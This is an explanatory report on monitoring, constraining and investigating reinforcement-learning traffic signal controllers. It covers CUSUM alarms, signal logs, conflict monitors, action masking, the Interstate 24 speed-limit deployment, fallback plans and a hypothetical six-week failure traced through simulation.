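Operators can check the controller's inputs by comparing current traffic with the training traffic, for example using the GEH distance. This can give the earliest warning, because traffic may change before queues grow. But it raises alarms about changes that the controller handles well, and it can miss a change like the road closure, where the queues looked ordinary but needed a different response.

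Faulty detectors need a separate check. *Measuring Traffic* (2008) describes a test that classifies a loop as good or bad for a whole day based on that day's samples. The test never flags an otherwise good loop for a moderate number of bad samples. A loop that failed for an hour every morning would produce bad samples only about 4 per cent of the time, so it might pass every day while giving the controller bad data at the peak.

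Operators can check the controller's decisions for unusual patterns, including the length of each green, the order of the phases, and how often a phase reaches its minimum or maximum. Hardware in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting greens but allows many bad timings. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) describes an incident during a strike by Los Angeles traffic engineers in 2006. Two employees allegedly reprogrammed the lights at four junctions to give the critical approaches long reds, and queues grew back into the airport. Comparing the green times with the usual ones would have shown the change immediately. Under adaptive control, operators have to compare green times with those in similar traffic. Even then, they can miss a frozen policy that has become outdated, because its decisions look the same as before.

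Outcomes include delay, stops, the longest wait on each approach, pedestrians' waits, and queues that spill back into the next junction. They can reveal a failure whatever its cause, but only after it has affected travellers, and they do not identify the cause. Traffic can also be dangerous when delay is low, as in Doha. The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) cites a study of 22 junctions in Tallahassee, Florida, where crash injuries were more severe at junctions with low delay. The explanation given is speeding and possible red-light violations.

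If the policy changes in service, the operator can also test each new version on a fixed set of recorded situations. The set should include rare ones, such as snow or a side road that has waited ten minutes. The test counts how many decisions differ from those of the version that engineers originally approved. Comparing each version only with the one before it is not enough, because fifty updates that each change 1 per cent of the decisions could together change half.

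A changed decision may be an improvement, so the operator also has to measure performance. The measures that Nguyen and colleagues define include the gap between a learner's final performance and its best. If that gap grows on the same test traffic, it would suggest forgetting. These tests don't measure performance in situations missing from the test set. In the merge experiment, comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy was an unreliable way to find bad policies.

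### Why the controller's own reward is a poor alarm

Monitoring the reward seems a natural way to detect problems because a learning controller may already calculate it every few seconds. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a statistical test for declining rewards. The test uses the relationship between rewards at different moments of a run, so it can detect a decline before the run ends. It detected declines faster and more often than three alternative tests, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

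However, the test can only detect failures that lower the reward. The throughput reward, for instance, stayed high while the side road got no green. A broken detector can even raise the reward. Suppose the reward is minus the total queue, with eight vehicles queuing north–south and three east–west, so that it equals −11. If the north–south loops fail and report zero, the reward rises to −3 as the controller starts to give that road too little green.

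Online learning makes the reward even less useful as an alarm, because the controller keeps adjusting its decisions to raise the reward. The reward also falls on busy days when nothing is wrong. A useful alarm must therefore track at least one outcome that the reward leaves out, preferably measured by sensors that the controller does not use.

### What signal logs record

Many modern signal controllers keep a high-resolution log of events, such as a phase turning green or a detector switching on, with times accurate to a tenth of a second. The standard list of event types grew from 45 in 2008 to 117 by 2019, according to the National Academies. FHWA's *A Methodology and Case Study* notes that most adaptive systems once did not share such data, but that by 2016 every major American manufacturer offered logging in at least one controller model.

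Software turns the logs into automated traffic signal performance measures, or ATSPMs. Many agencies use an open-source program developed by Utah's transportation department. Its measures include:

- **Split failures**, greens that ended before the queue had cleared. The program infers them from how long vehicles covered the stop-line detector during the green and at the start of the following red.
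- **Wait time**, the longest wait for each movement in each cycle, counted from when a detector first registers a vehicle.
- **Pedestrian delay**, the time from a push of the button to the walk signal. It is an upper limit, since people who arrive later wait less.
- **Phase termination**, the reason each green ended. If a phase keeps reaching its maximum in the middle of the night, a detector is probably stuck, and the program can send an alert.
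- **Red-light entries**, which can reveal a neglected side road. In one study that the National Academies cite, raising a side street's green from 20 to 24 per cent of the cycle cut red-light running there by about 34 per cent.

Version 5 of the program does not measure how far a queue extends beyond the detectors, although researchers have proposed a way to do so. An operator who relies on the program could therefore miss spillback. Most of the program's measures also use the same detectors as the controller, so one fault can cause errors in both. Location data from phones and vehicles give an independent estimate of delay, but they do not cover pedestrians or show why a green light ended.

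The larger problem is that agencies seldom look at the measures. In a 2025 survey by the National Academies, 33 American state agencies had ATSPMs based on signal logs. Of these, 78 per cent reviewed the reports for possible timing changes only ad hoc, and four agencies did so weekly or more often. Thirteen checked daily for equipment faults. Of the 35 agencies with any kind of ATSPM, only three used them to study several modes of travel together. Almost all the agencies planning to expand their use of the logs named staff shortages as an obstacle. The National Academies call for more automatic alerts, which would not depend on staff checking charts.

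### A cumulative-sum alarm

One option for such an alert is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory quality control. It adds up small daily excesses and triggers an alert when the total is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose that average delay at a junction was 40 seconds when the controller worked as intended, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds from day to day. Each evening the operator calculates

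S(today) = max( 0, S(yesterday) + today's delay − 40 − 2 )

and investigates if S exceeds 20. The 2 seconds are an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Starting from zero, daily delays of 45, 41, 47, 44 and 39 seconds give sums of 3, 2, 7, 9 and 6. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of good days cannot hide a later decline.

If the average rises to 44 seconds and stays there, S grows by an average of 2 a day and reaches 20 in about ten days. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the rise that the operator wants to catch, because this gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms.

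How often the alarm sounds by chance depends on the limit. If daily delays follow a normal distribution and each day is independent of the last, a standard approximation for the average number of days until an alarm is

( e^(−2db) + 2db − 1 ) / ( 2d² )

Here d is the rise in average delay minus the allowance, all divided by the standard deviation, and b is the alarm limit divided by the standard deviation, plus 1.17. With no rise, d is −2/5, or −0.4. With a rise of 4 seconds, d is +0.4.

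| Alarm limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 44 s |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 74 days | 7 days |
| 20 s | 179 days | 10 days |
| 25 s | 415 days | 12 days |
| 30 s | 944 days | 15 days |

Each 5-second increase in the limit delays detection by two or three days and more than doubles the time between false alarms. A simpler rule that uses one day's data at a time does much worse. To give a false alarm only every 179 days, it would have to exclude any day below about 53 seconds, and it would then take an average of 24 days to detect the rise to 44 seconds.

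Two false alarms a year are tolerable at one junction, but a city with 100 junctions would get about 200. Laszka and colleagues choose the sensitivity by weighing the work of investigating false alarms against the harm done before detection. At a junction with 20,000 vehicles a day, an extra 4 seconds per vehicle adds up to 22 vehicle-hours of delay a day. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 seconds therefore adds about 110 vehicle-hours of delay per genuine fault and avoids 1.6 false alarms a year. If each false alarm takes an engineer half a day and a genuine fault occurs once in ten years, the added delay and the engineer's time saved are similar in size. If faults occur every other year, the lower limit is clearly better.

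Real delays are correlated from day to day because bad weather and school holidays last for several days. A day-to-day correlation of 0.3 would make false alarms roughly four times as frequent. Separate baselines for each day of the week and for holidays would help.

However, the baseline must not change with the controller's performance. If an operator recalculates it every month and average delay rises by a second a month, delay never exceeds the baseline by more than the allowance. After a year, delay would have risen by 12 seconds to 52, and any alarms would have come from random variation.

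### Worse control or heavier traffic?

Even a correct alarm shows only that delay has risen. The controller may be working as well as before, with delay rising because more people are driving, so the operator needs to estimate what the delay would have been under a different control method.

Operators can compare the junction with similar junctions still running the old control. If delay rises by 4 seconds at the junction and by 3 seconds at the comparison sites, only about 1 second of the rise can be attributed to the controller. Delay at the sites should have followed the same trend before the change. The sites should also be far enough apart that drivers who avoid one do not divert to the other. Diversion to a comparison site would increase delay there and make the controller look better than it is. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which deals with internet traffic,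 sets the same condition for tests confined to one part of a network. An operator who updates every junction on the same day has no comparison site, so it makes sense to update some junctions later.

A good comparison site also improves the CUSUM alarm. Suppose daily delays at both sites have a standard deviation of 5 seconds and a correlation of 0.7. The difference between the two sites' delays then has a standard deviation of only 3.9 seconds. An alarm on this difference, with the same allowance and limit, still detects a 4-second deterioration in about ten days but gives a false alarm only once every three and a half years.

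Operators can also alternate the controller with the fallback plan, the tested timings to which the junction can return. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. Both plans run at the same junction, and if the operator randomises the order, days with heavy traffic should fall about equally on each. If daily results have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the operator needs about 25 days under each plan for an 80 per cent chance of confirming a difference of 4 seconds. A controller that learns online should not update during the test.

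Switching every hour yields more comparisons but creates carryover. If the fallback plan leaves a long queue when the controller takes over at eight o'clock, the resulting delay is counted against the controller. In the model used in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), carryover keeps the error of a simple comparison from shrinking faster than one over the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes at least eight times as long. A corrected estimate needs only a little more than four times as long. Ignoring data from just after each switch also helps considerably. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of such experiments to measure how long carryover lasts. At most junctions queues disappear overnight, so a whole day is a natural interval between switches.

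The operator can also simulate the fallback plan with the arrivals recorded that day. Suppose measured delay was 44 seconds, and simulated delay is 43 seconds under the current controller and 47 under the fallback plan. The simulator reproduces the measured delay fairly well, and the fallback plan would have done worse, so heavier traffic is the likelier explanation. This method requires counts of arrivals upstream, not departures at the stop line. It also assumes that the same drivers would have taken the same route under either plan.

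### When drivers adapt during the test

Alternation has a related weakness, because drivers who choose a route by habit respond to a junction's usual conditions, which during the test are a mixture of those under the two plans.

Suppose delay is 42 seconds under the fallback plan and 38 under the controller as long as nobody changes route. If the controller ran permanently, the shorter delay would attract drivers from other streets over several weeks, and the extra traffic would add 8 seconds. Delay would settle at 46 seconds, 4 more than under the fallback plan.

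Now the operator alternates the two plans daily. Drivers notice about half the improvement, so about half the extra traffic appears, and it comes every day because people don't check which plan is running. Delay is 42 seconds on the controller's days and 46 on the fallback plan's days. The operator would wrongly conclude that the controller is 4 seconds better, and running the same test for longer would only make them more confident in that conclusion.

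Discarding the first hour or day of data after each switch does not remove this error, because drivers take weeks to adapt. Each plan would have to run for months, which leaves few comparisons, and seasonal changes could distort them. Comparison areas are a better choice, as long as each is large enough to include both the streets that drivers leave and the ones they join. Delay at one junction can rise simply because it has taken traffic from neighbouring junctions, so the operator should compare journey times across the whole area.

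### How well have such alarms worked?

*Statistical Anomaly Detection via Composite Hypothesis Testing for Markov Models* (2017) reports results for a method of detecting unusual traffic jams. With a target false-alarm rate of 0.001, the method would have flagged six abnormal jams within five minutes of their start. Users of the navigation app Waze had also reported these jams as unusual, but there was no authoritative record of which jams were abnormal, so the real error rates are unknown. Even if the method met its target, a city that ran the test once a minute on a single street would get a false alarm about every 17 hours. The method also does not show whether a bad signal or a crash caused a jam.

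Laszka and colleagues' work is closer to signal control. Their detector is based on a statistical model of normal traffic, and they evaluated it in a traffic simulator against attackers who tamper with signal schedules. However, tampering begins at a definite moment, and the attackers in their model try to cause as much congestion as possible. A detector that catches such tampering might still miss a learning controller that shortens a side road's green light by a second every month.

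Chatterjee, Liao and Davis (2017), in *A statistical process control approach using cumulative sum control chart analysis*, applied CUSUM to another kind of road equipment, using it to check data from sensors that weigh trucks as they drive over them and to calibrate those sensors. No comparable trial on a signal controller seems to have been published, so the detection times in the table above are calculations. An operator could test them by gradually degrading a copy of the policy in a simulator, with day-to-day variation taken from the junction's own logs, and counting the days until the alarm sounds.

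## How can the harm a learning controller does be limited in advance?

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has begun, so engineers can also set fixed limits in advance on what a controller is able to do, whatever it has learned. These limits make up its safety envelope. Hardware enforces some of them, while others work only if people follow a procedure.

### The conflict monitor

The strictest limit is the conflict monitor, a separate electronic unit in the signal cabinet. It checks the voltages that reach the lights, not how the controller decided which lights to turn on. According to Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit Operations Manual*, it checks for conflicting greens and for movements whose lights have all lost power, whether the cause is the controller, a faulty switch or bad wiring.

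When the monitor detects a conflict, it sets all the junction's lights flashing until a technician repairs the fault, according to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*. The Texas transportation department's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for every light to flash red, so that drivers stop and take turns. In some countries the lights go dark instead. Either way, the junction loses much of its capacity, but crossing streams of traffic no longer have green lights at the same time.

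The monitor gives the same protection against a frozen policy, an online learner and a hacked controller, because none of them can alter it. It depends on a card that specifies which greens conflict. In WSDOT's *Test Method T 423* (2024), from Washington State, a technician replaces that card with a laboratory card and then simulates conflicting greens and power failures. This shows that the unit works, but someone has to check the junction's own card separately. The monitor also cannot detect a signal head that the wind has turned towards the wrong road. Roadworks may have no monitor, because FHWA's *Interpretation Letter 4(09)-10(I)* (2011) treats it as recommended, not compulsory, for temporary and portable signals.

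The monitor does nothing about bad timing. A policy could hold a side road at red all day without triggering it.

### Limits on time

Timing limits prevent the controller from setting greens too short to use or changing the signals too quickly to be safe. A minimum green gives drivers time to react and a short queue time to clear. The clearance time (yellow, then red on every road) gives vehicles time to leave the junction before the next green.

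A maximum green, meant to protect the other roads, does not guarantee them a turn if the controller chooses the order of the phases. Suppose a junction has one phase for the main road's straight-ahead traffic, one for its left turns and one for the side road. A policy can alternate between the first two forever without exceeding the maximum for either, so the side road never gets a green. Preventing this requires a maximum wait for each movement, including pedestrians.

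A maximum wait for a side road can reduce the traffic the main road can carry. In the earlier example of the stranded side road, the main road lost 14 seconds each time the controller served the side road. If the controller has to do this every 120 seconds, the main road can pass 53 vehicles a minute instead of 60. If 55 arrive each minute during the peak, the main road's queue grows by two vehicles a minute until the peak ends.

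A junction can also obey all these rules and still be part of a gridlock. For example, suppose four junctions surround a city block, with a full queue along each side. The first driver in each queue wants to turn onto the next side of the block, which has no room. No conflicting greens appear and every road gets its turn, but nobody can move. To prevent this, a controller has to withhold green when the road ahead is full. That rule needs working detectors beyond the junction, and it can conflict with the maximum wait, so the designer has to decide in advance which of the two takes priority. Timing limits also don't stop drivers' route choices from making the controller work against its purpose, a problem the P0 policy was meant to prevent.

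### Action masking

Designers can build safety rules into the policy's choice of phase by masking. Suppose a policy would choose phase A with a probability of 50 per cent, B with 30 and C with 20, but B is not yet safe. The mask sets B's probability to zero and rescales A's to 71 per cent and C's to 29. An override instead lets the policy choose from all the phases, then replaces any forbidden choice.

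Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two at a simulated junction in Lemgo, Germany, using rush-hour traffic measured there. Their rules specify which phase may follow which and after how long. For example, one phase that includes pedestrians has to last at least ten seconds. A third version added rules for drivers' comfort, to stop the lights from turning red on all roads and then green again for the road that had just had green. The team trained five controllers of each kind. The table gives averages, in seconds, for the three of each kind that earned the most reward.

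| Type of limit | Time to cross the junction | Longest vehicle wait | Longest pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override, safety rules | 53.1 | 62.2 | 14.1 |
| Mask, safety rules | 50.5 | 53.3 | 18.7 |
| Mask, safety and comfort rules | 51.4 | 58.4 | 14.8 |

Masking made training more reliable. Two of the five controllers with an override settled on a poor policy, while none of the masked ones did. The comfort rules added 0.9 seconds to the average crossing time, less than the typical difference between two training runs with the same rules. All three versions had safety rules, so the experiment does not show how those rules affect performance.

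The pedestrians' column shows that their longest waits were a third longer with the safety mask than with the override, even though every decision behind the increase was legal. The reward weighted a second of pedestrian waiting a quarter as heavily as a second of vehicle waiting, so the policy could earn more reward by favouring vehicles. Two of the five safety-masked controllers still kept pedestrians' waits at about 15 seconds, so the outcome depended partly on chance in training, and a designer who tested only one of those two would have missed the problem.

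Masks can also enforce more complicated rules. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated signals along a main road follow the standard American scheme of eight phase combinations. After each change, the mask forces the policy to keep the new phase until its minimum green has ended.

### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

The best field evidence on such limits comes from a 17-mile stretch of motorway, Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where a learned policy has set the variable speed limits since 8 March 2024. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and the first weeks. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports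 on the first six months.

The team trained the policy in a simulator on a seven-mile stretch with eight overhead signs, assuming that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey them. The reward favoured low limits in congestion, gradual slowing ahead of a queue, and high limits on a clear road. The same policy runs at each of 67 sign locations on the real motorway. Every 30 seconds it chooses a limit from 30 to 70 miles per hour, based on local speeds, how densely vehicles occupy the road, and the limit chosen at the next sign ahead.

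A mask enforces the national rule that limits may fall by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. If the next sign shows 40, the sign before it can show 30, 40 or 50. Three overrides then correct the result. One keeps the posted limit close to the actual speed of traffic, another applies the legal maximum for that stretch, and the third removes a single high limit between two lower ones.

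Over six months and 34 million decisions, the policy's choice took effect unchanged 81 per cent of the time westbound and 87 per cent eastbound. Most of the overrides occurred at signs with a lower legal maximum, which the training had not included. Without those signs, the figure is about 98 per cent in both directions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the overrides are infrequent.

That conclusion is fair for the average day but less so for the hours that matter most. On an empty road at night, the right limit is nearly always 70, and any sensible rule would choose it. In the eastbound afternoon peak, the overrides changed 13.5 per cent of decisions, even excluding the specially capped signs. These figures also count choices the mask has already restricted as the policy's own, so the 98 per cent figure understates how much the rules shape the signs.

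The learned policy outperformed the rule-based one it replaced. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, it showed the lowest limit to 88.6 per cent of simulated drivers about to meet traffic slower than 30 miles per hour, compared with 74.4 per cent for the old rules. False warnings were equally rare under both. The learned policy also reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, against just over two minutes for the old rules. The 88.6 per cent figure came from the team's cameras, and the roadside radar that feeds the policy would have given 98 per cent.

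The crash figures are much weaker evidence. The abstract reports a 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate, which appears to combine two changes. Crashes where the signs were showing reduced limits, or would have been, fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14 per cent. Crashes elsewhere rose from 23.6 to 26.5, or 12 per cent. The total barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. The year after the signs went live began in June 2023, so the signs followed the old rules for most of it, and any effect they had cannot be credited to learning.

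The deployment shows that a policy trained in a simulator can run on a real road within fixed rules, even though the road's data differed measurably from the simulator's. Traffic signals are a harder case because drivers can ignore a badly chosen speed limit but have to wait at a badly timed red light.

### Giving the policy less to decide

A designer can also let the policy adjust an engineer's timing plan instead of choosing phases. *GuideLight* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated controller in which four phases always follow in the same order. The policy can lengthen each green by five seconds, shorten it by five or leave it unchanged, and a mask keeps the total cycle length between a minimum and a maximum. Training also rewards the policy for imitating the cycle lengths that SCATS would set.

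This design prevents a side road from being stranded, because every phase runs in every cycle. It also limits sudden errors, because the cycle length can change by at most 20 seconds at a time. But the same limit slows its response to a real emergency. Doubling a 30-second green takes six decisions, or over ten minutes if the policy makes one per cycle. Small changes in the wrong direction can still add up, and the policy observes only traffic flow, which can misrepresent demand if vehicles are counted at the stop line. The fixed order also prevents the policy from skipping a risky phase, which Doha's engineers chose to do at quiet times.

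Another approach restricts the form of the rule. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, call a policy regulatable if it gives each combination of phases a score g, chooses the highest, and meets this condition for every measurement s(i):

∂g / ∂s(i) ≥ 0 in every state, or ∂g / ∂s(i) ≤ 0 in every state

Under this definition, raising one measurement always moves the score in the same direction. If the ninth vehicle in a queue raises that road's score, the twentieth cannot lower it. With a neural network, this is not guaranteed for a queue longer than any in its training data. The definition still allows a score that falls steadily as the queue grows, so an engineer has to check the direction for each measurement. It also allows a weight that is far too small for a side road.

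At a simulated junction in Murray, Utah, with recorded traffic volumes, the best method for training a readable policy in service reduced delay by up to 19.4 per cent compared with actuated control. An unrestricted neural network did better, so requiring a readable rule gave up some of the possible improvement. The actuated controller had a maximum green time of 300 seconds, which is far longer than usual and may have made it easier to beat.

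Designers can also train a network and then fit a readable rule to its decisions. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) does this with simulated traffic from Hangzhou. The resulting rule resembles max-pressure control, with a small bonus for keeping the current phase, and average travel times were 19 per cent shorter than with max-pressure control. A readable rule does not prevent failures on its own, but an engineer who reads the rule has a chance to find them before release.

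### Bounded online learning or a frozen policy

If the policy learns in service, its designer can limit how far each update moves it. PPO, a widely used training method, compares the probability of an action before and after an update:

r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The method removes the policy's incentive to move r, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for instance, the policy gains nothing more by raising a probability of 5 per cent above 6 per cent in one update. This prevents most sudden jumps but does not strictly forbid them. The policy can still drift over many updates, since thirteen increases of a fifth take the same action from 5 per cent to more than half. The operator therefore also needs to limit how far the policy moves in total from the version that engineers approved.

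Engineers disagree about whether this kind of bounded learning is good enough to use on real streets. The alternative is to freeze the policy and retrain it periodically. Both sides can cite the experiments by Ault and colleagues, who let several methods learn on repeated simulated days at the Utah junction.

PPO's results are one argument for freezing. It improved smoothly, as intended, but took about 15 days to match actuated control in light and medium traffic and never matched it in heavy traffic. CMA-ES, which explored more widely, did worse than actuated control for at least 600 days and needed nearly 4,000 more days to become stable. It eventually found a very good policy, but no city would accept the years of congestion before that. Interstate 24 is another argument for freezing. The team there took its policy from the simulator and had made 16 tested software releases by December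 2024, and neither paper describes any learning on the road.

The main evidence for online learning comes from the method that achieved the 19.4 per cent. A neural network learns in the background, while a regulatable policy copies the choices the network rates highest and controls the lights. In light and medium traffic, this policy outperformed actuated control after one day. In Alegre and colleagues' simulation, waits were longer once learning stopped, which also supports online learning. A frozen policy that needs a month of tests before each release cannot adapt to a change that lasts three weeks.

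The Utah result is less favourable to online learning than it looks. In heavy traffic, the regulatable policy overtook actuated control only after 20 days, when the researchers cut the share of random trial actions from 5 per cent to zero. This supports learning for a limited time and then stopping. The experiments also repeated the same day's demand, so they did not test adaptation to changing traffic.

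On this evidence, freezing the policy is the better default. Bounded learning becomes reasonable when the policy has only a few adjustable numbers, because engineers can then test it at the limits. Three numbers, each with a minimum and a maximum, have eight extreme combinations, and engineers can simulate all of them, plus a sample from the middle, before deployment. The Utah policy has 352 adjustable numbers, so engineers cannot approve it in advance for every value it might learn.

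### Approval and staged release

Approval before release stops the failures that someone thought to test for. On Interstate 24, each new version of the controller first runs for about a month on live data without controlling the signs. It must then pass a checklist while connected to the state's traffic software. After release, the team keeps a copy running alongside it to find faults quickly.

A city can introduce a signal controller in four stages, each of which exposes it to something new. In the first stage, offline replay, engineers feed recorded traffic to the policy, which reveals software crashes, forbidden requests and strange decisions in rare conditions. In the second stage, the policy receives live data but does not control the lights, which also reveals late readings and broken detectors.

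Neither stage can show whether traffic would improve. Suppose the policy would switch to the side road now, but the existing controller keeps the main road green. Ten seconds later, the policy receives queues that its own decision would not have produced, and from then on it responds to traffic shaped by the other controller. Running without control was more informative on Interstate 24, because the team could check whether a sign would have warned of slow traffic without needing drivers to obey it.

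In the third stage, the policy controls one junction. Engineers can now measure its effect on queues there, but they may think it has reduced congestion when it has only moved it to the next junction. Suppose the test junction passes five more vehicles per 90-second cycle and the next junction has room for only three of them. The queue at the next junction then grows by two vehicles per cycle, or 80 an hour, while delay at the test junction falls. A trial at one junction also cannot show what happens when neighbouring controllers learn at the same time, and it may change too few journeys for drivers to look for other routes.

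The fourth stage, a corridor, includes the platoons and queues that pass between neighbouring junctions. It leaves out parallel streets, so the measurements have to cover those too, and continue long enough for drivers to adapt. The Interstate 24 team went in one day from running its controller without control of the signs to using it at all 67 locations. That was easier to justify than it would be for a city's signals, because rule-based software had already been setting speed limits on the same signs.

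### The fallback plan

When the other limits fail, the operator needs a fallback plan that can carry the day's traffic, and flashing red is a poor substitute for one. A recent fixed-time plan is a good choice because it works without detectors, so the data faults that may have caused the problem will not affect it.

The fallback plan also needs a written trigger, which the police in Gurugram did not have for their overrides. Fast failures need automatic triggers, such as no data from an approach for a minute, or a queue that blocks the junction behind for two cycles. An unusual number of overrides could be another, provided the threshold allows for peak hours. An engineer should review a slow rise in delay before any switch, because heavier traffic may be the cause. After an automatic switch, the fallback plan should stay in place until a person approves the return to the learning controller,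 or the junction could keep switching between the two.

A trigger cannot undo the harm that came before it, and switching to the fallback plan can cause more. At the junction described earlier, each approach can discharge 30 vehicles a minute and phase changes lose no time. Suppose the controller has given the northern approach 65 per cent of the green for two years, and drivers have responded, so that 18 vehicles a minute now arrive from the north and 8 from the east. The fallback plan predates this shift and splits the green evenly, so the northern approach can pass only 15 vehicles a minute. Its queue grows by three vehicles a minute, or 90 in half an hour, while the eastern approach has more green than it needs.

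The operator can reduce this risk by testing the fallback plan every year against current arrivals and, when the fault is not dangerous, shifting green time by a few points per cycle. Some disturbance will remain until drivers change their routes again. A jump in delay just after a controller is removed is therefore weak evidence that the controller had been working well.

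## How can investigators trace a failure to the design, the operation or the data?

Once the fallback plan is running, the city still has to find out why the controller failed, or it may reinstall the same fault. There is seldom a single cause. A wrong vehicle count may do little harm if the controller's policy is frozen, and weekly retraining may work well for years if the counts are good, but the two together can badly disrupt traffic at a junction. Investigators learn more by asking how much of the harm would have remained if somebody had done one thing differently than by arguing over which cause was the real one. To answer that question for each possible change, they have to rerun the events with only that change made.

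### The records

High-resolution signal logs contain the phases and detector events but not the policy that chose between them. Investigators need considerably more than these logs.

| Record | What investigators can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the policy, with its training data and random seeds | Whether the rule changed, and whether training again produces a similar rule |
| The reward's exact formula, with dates of any change | Whether the score matched what the city wanted |
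| Raw detector data and the cleaned inputs | Whether an error began on the street or in the software |
| Each decision, its inputs and the probability of each option | What the controller was responding to |
| Overrides by masks, operators and police | Whether the policy chose the signal at all |
| Configuration changes, including the data supplier's | What changed shortly before the results did |
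| Maintenance calls and alarms, with the response to each | Who knew of a fault, and when |

Most of this data takes up little storage. A controller that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, and at 200 bytes each, a year of them takes up about 630 megabytes. Raw video needs far more space, so a city might keep only sample hours. Organisation can be a bigger obstacle than storage. Gurugram's authority could not fill in the last row because it does not log minor breakdowns separately.

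### A side road over six weeks

The following incident is hypothetical. A controller divides green time between a main road and a side road. It counts the side road's queue with a data supplier's camera, and its reward is the negative of the total queue, calculated from the same counts. The designer's software retrains the policy every Sunday night and installs the new version automatically. The operator measures delay separately, using vehicles' location data, and the average delay on the side road is 41 seconds.

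On a Monday, the supplier shortens the camera's detection zone from 60 metres to 30 without telling anyone. The zone now holds five cars instead of ten, so the controller receives a count of five whether five or ten are waiting. Long queues get too little green time, and delay rises to 51 seconds. On Wednesday a cumulative-sum alarm sounds. The engineer on duty blames nearby roadworks and closes the alarm.

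On Sunday the policy retrains on data in which a long red never seems to hold up more than five cars on the side road. The new policy keeps the side road at red for longer. Each retraining makes only part of this change, so delay keeps rising and averages 83 seconds in week six.

The investigators begin with the dates. The supplier's configuration log shows the change of zone, and the feed confirms it, because a fifth of the counts before that Monday exceeded five and none did afterwards. Saved video shows nine cars when the feed reported five. The investigators then run the original policy and the current one on the inputs recorded in week six. The original policy chooses the side road in 24 per cent of decisions and the current one in 15 per cent. Because the inputs are identical, the policy itself must have changed.

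### Why the logs cannot supply the missing delays

This comparison shows differences in decisions but not in delays, because the recorded queues resulted from another policy's choices, as they do in a trial that does not control the lights. *contextual* (2018), a paper on software for testing decision rules, calls such logs partial feedback.

One way round this is to use only moments when the two policies agree. That can work for online advertising, where showing one visitor an advert hardly affects the next visitor. At a junction, queues carry over from one decision to the next, so the policies would have to agree for the whole period. If they agree on 95 per cent of decisions, independently each time, the chance that they agree throughout is about 5 per cent for ten minutes and about one in a hundred million for an hour.

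Statisticians call the general problem off-policy evaluation. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022) extend it to logs from policies that never choose at random, which include many frozen controllers. They applied their method to coupons on an online platform. But it covers contextual bandits, problems in which a decision does not affect later situations, and traffic signals do not fit that description.

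Retraining also makes failures harder to trace. Suppose investigators want to know what would have happened if the policy had not learned from week one. They can keep the data from later weeks as recorded (replay), or let the altered controller run and collect its own (intervention). *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that no amount of replay can, in general, give the answer to intervention, because two environments can match on every possible replay and still respond differently to a changed learner.

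Rege proves that replay and intervention can even give opposite answers. In some two-round problems, replay suggests that giving an experience less weight would have improved the result, while intervention shows that it would have made the result worse. Rege's explanation is that a disappointing result can push a learner towards a better choice. This is best taken as an intuition, because under the update formula printed in the paper, a reward of zero would not change the learner.

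Logs are enough if three conditions hold. The learner must affect later data only through its decisions, investigators must know how likely each decision was, and every decision the altered learner might make must have had some chance of appearing in the log. A junction may well meet the first condition, because drivers respond to the lights and not to the network's weights. But if the controller always chooses its highest-rated phase, the other phases have no chance of appearing in the log. Even with some randomness, an hour of decisions would produce too few useful matches with the altered learner's choices.

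Rege also shows that replay becomes accurate when learning steps are small and no action is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The error then shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the error to about a quarter. This could justify using replay for a single small update, but not for five consecutive retrainings that raised the delay from 51 seconds to 83.

### Running the six weeks again

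The investigators therefore need a simulator in which queues build up and drivers change route. They take arrivals from a loop far upstream, which the camera change did not affect. By week six, the side road has lost a tenth of its traffic to other streets. Simulating the junction without the fault gives a delay of 36 seconds with those reduced arrivals, and 40 seconds when the simulated drivers can return to the side road. Using the recorded traffic would have overstated the rise in delay by four seconds and left out the drivers who took a longer route.

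When run with the conditions that actually occurred, the simulator gives a delay of 40 seconds before the change and 80 in week six, compared with measured delays of 41 and 83. The investigators have to report these errors with their results, because with errors of this size, a difference of two or three seconds between runs means very little. They should also vary the share of drivers who change route, since a simulator that accurately reproduces what happened can still be wrong about what would have happened under different conditions.

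| Simulated run | Side road's delay in week six |
|---|---|
| Everything as it happened | 80 s |
| Original policy put back for week six, feed still wrong | 50 s |
| Feed corrected for week six, current policy kept | 68 s |
| Feed correct throughout, weekly retraining on | 40 s |
| Feed wrong throughout, retraining off | 50 s |
| Engineer acts on the alarm and gets the feed corrected before Sunday | 40 s |

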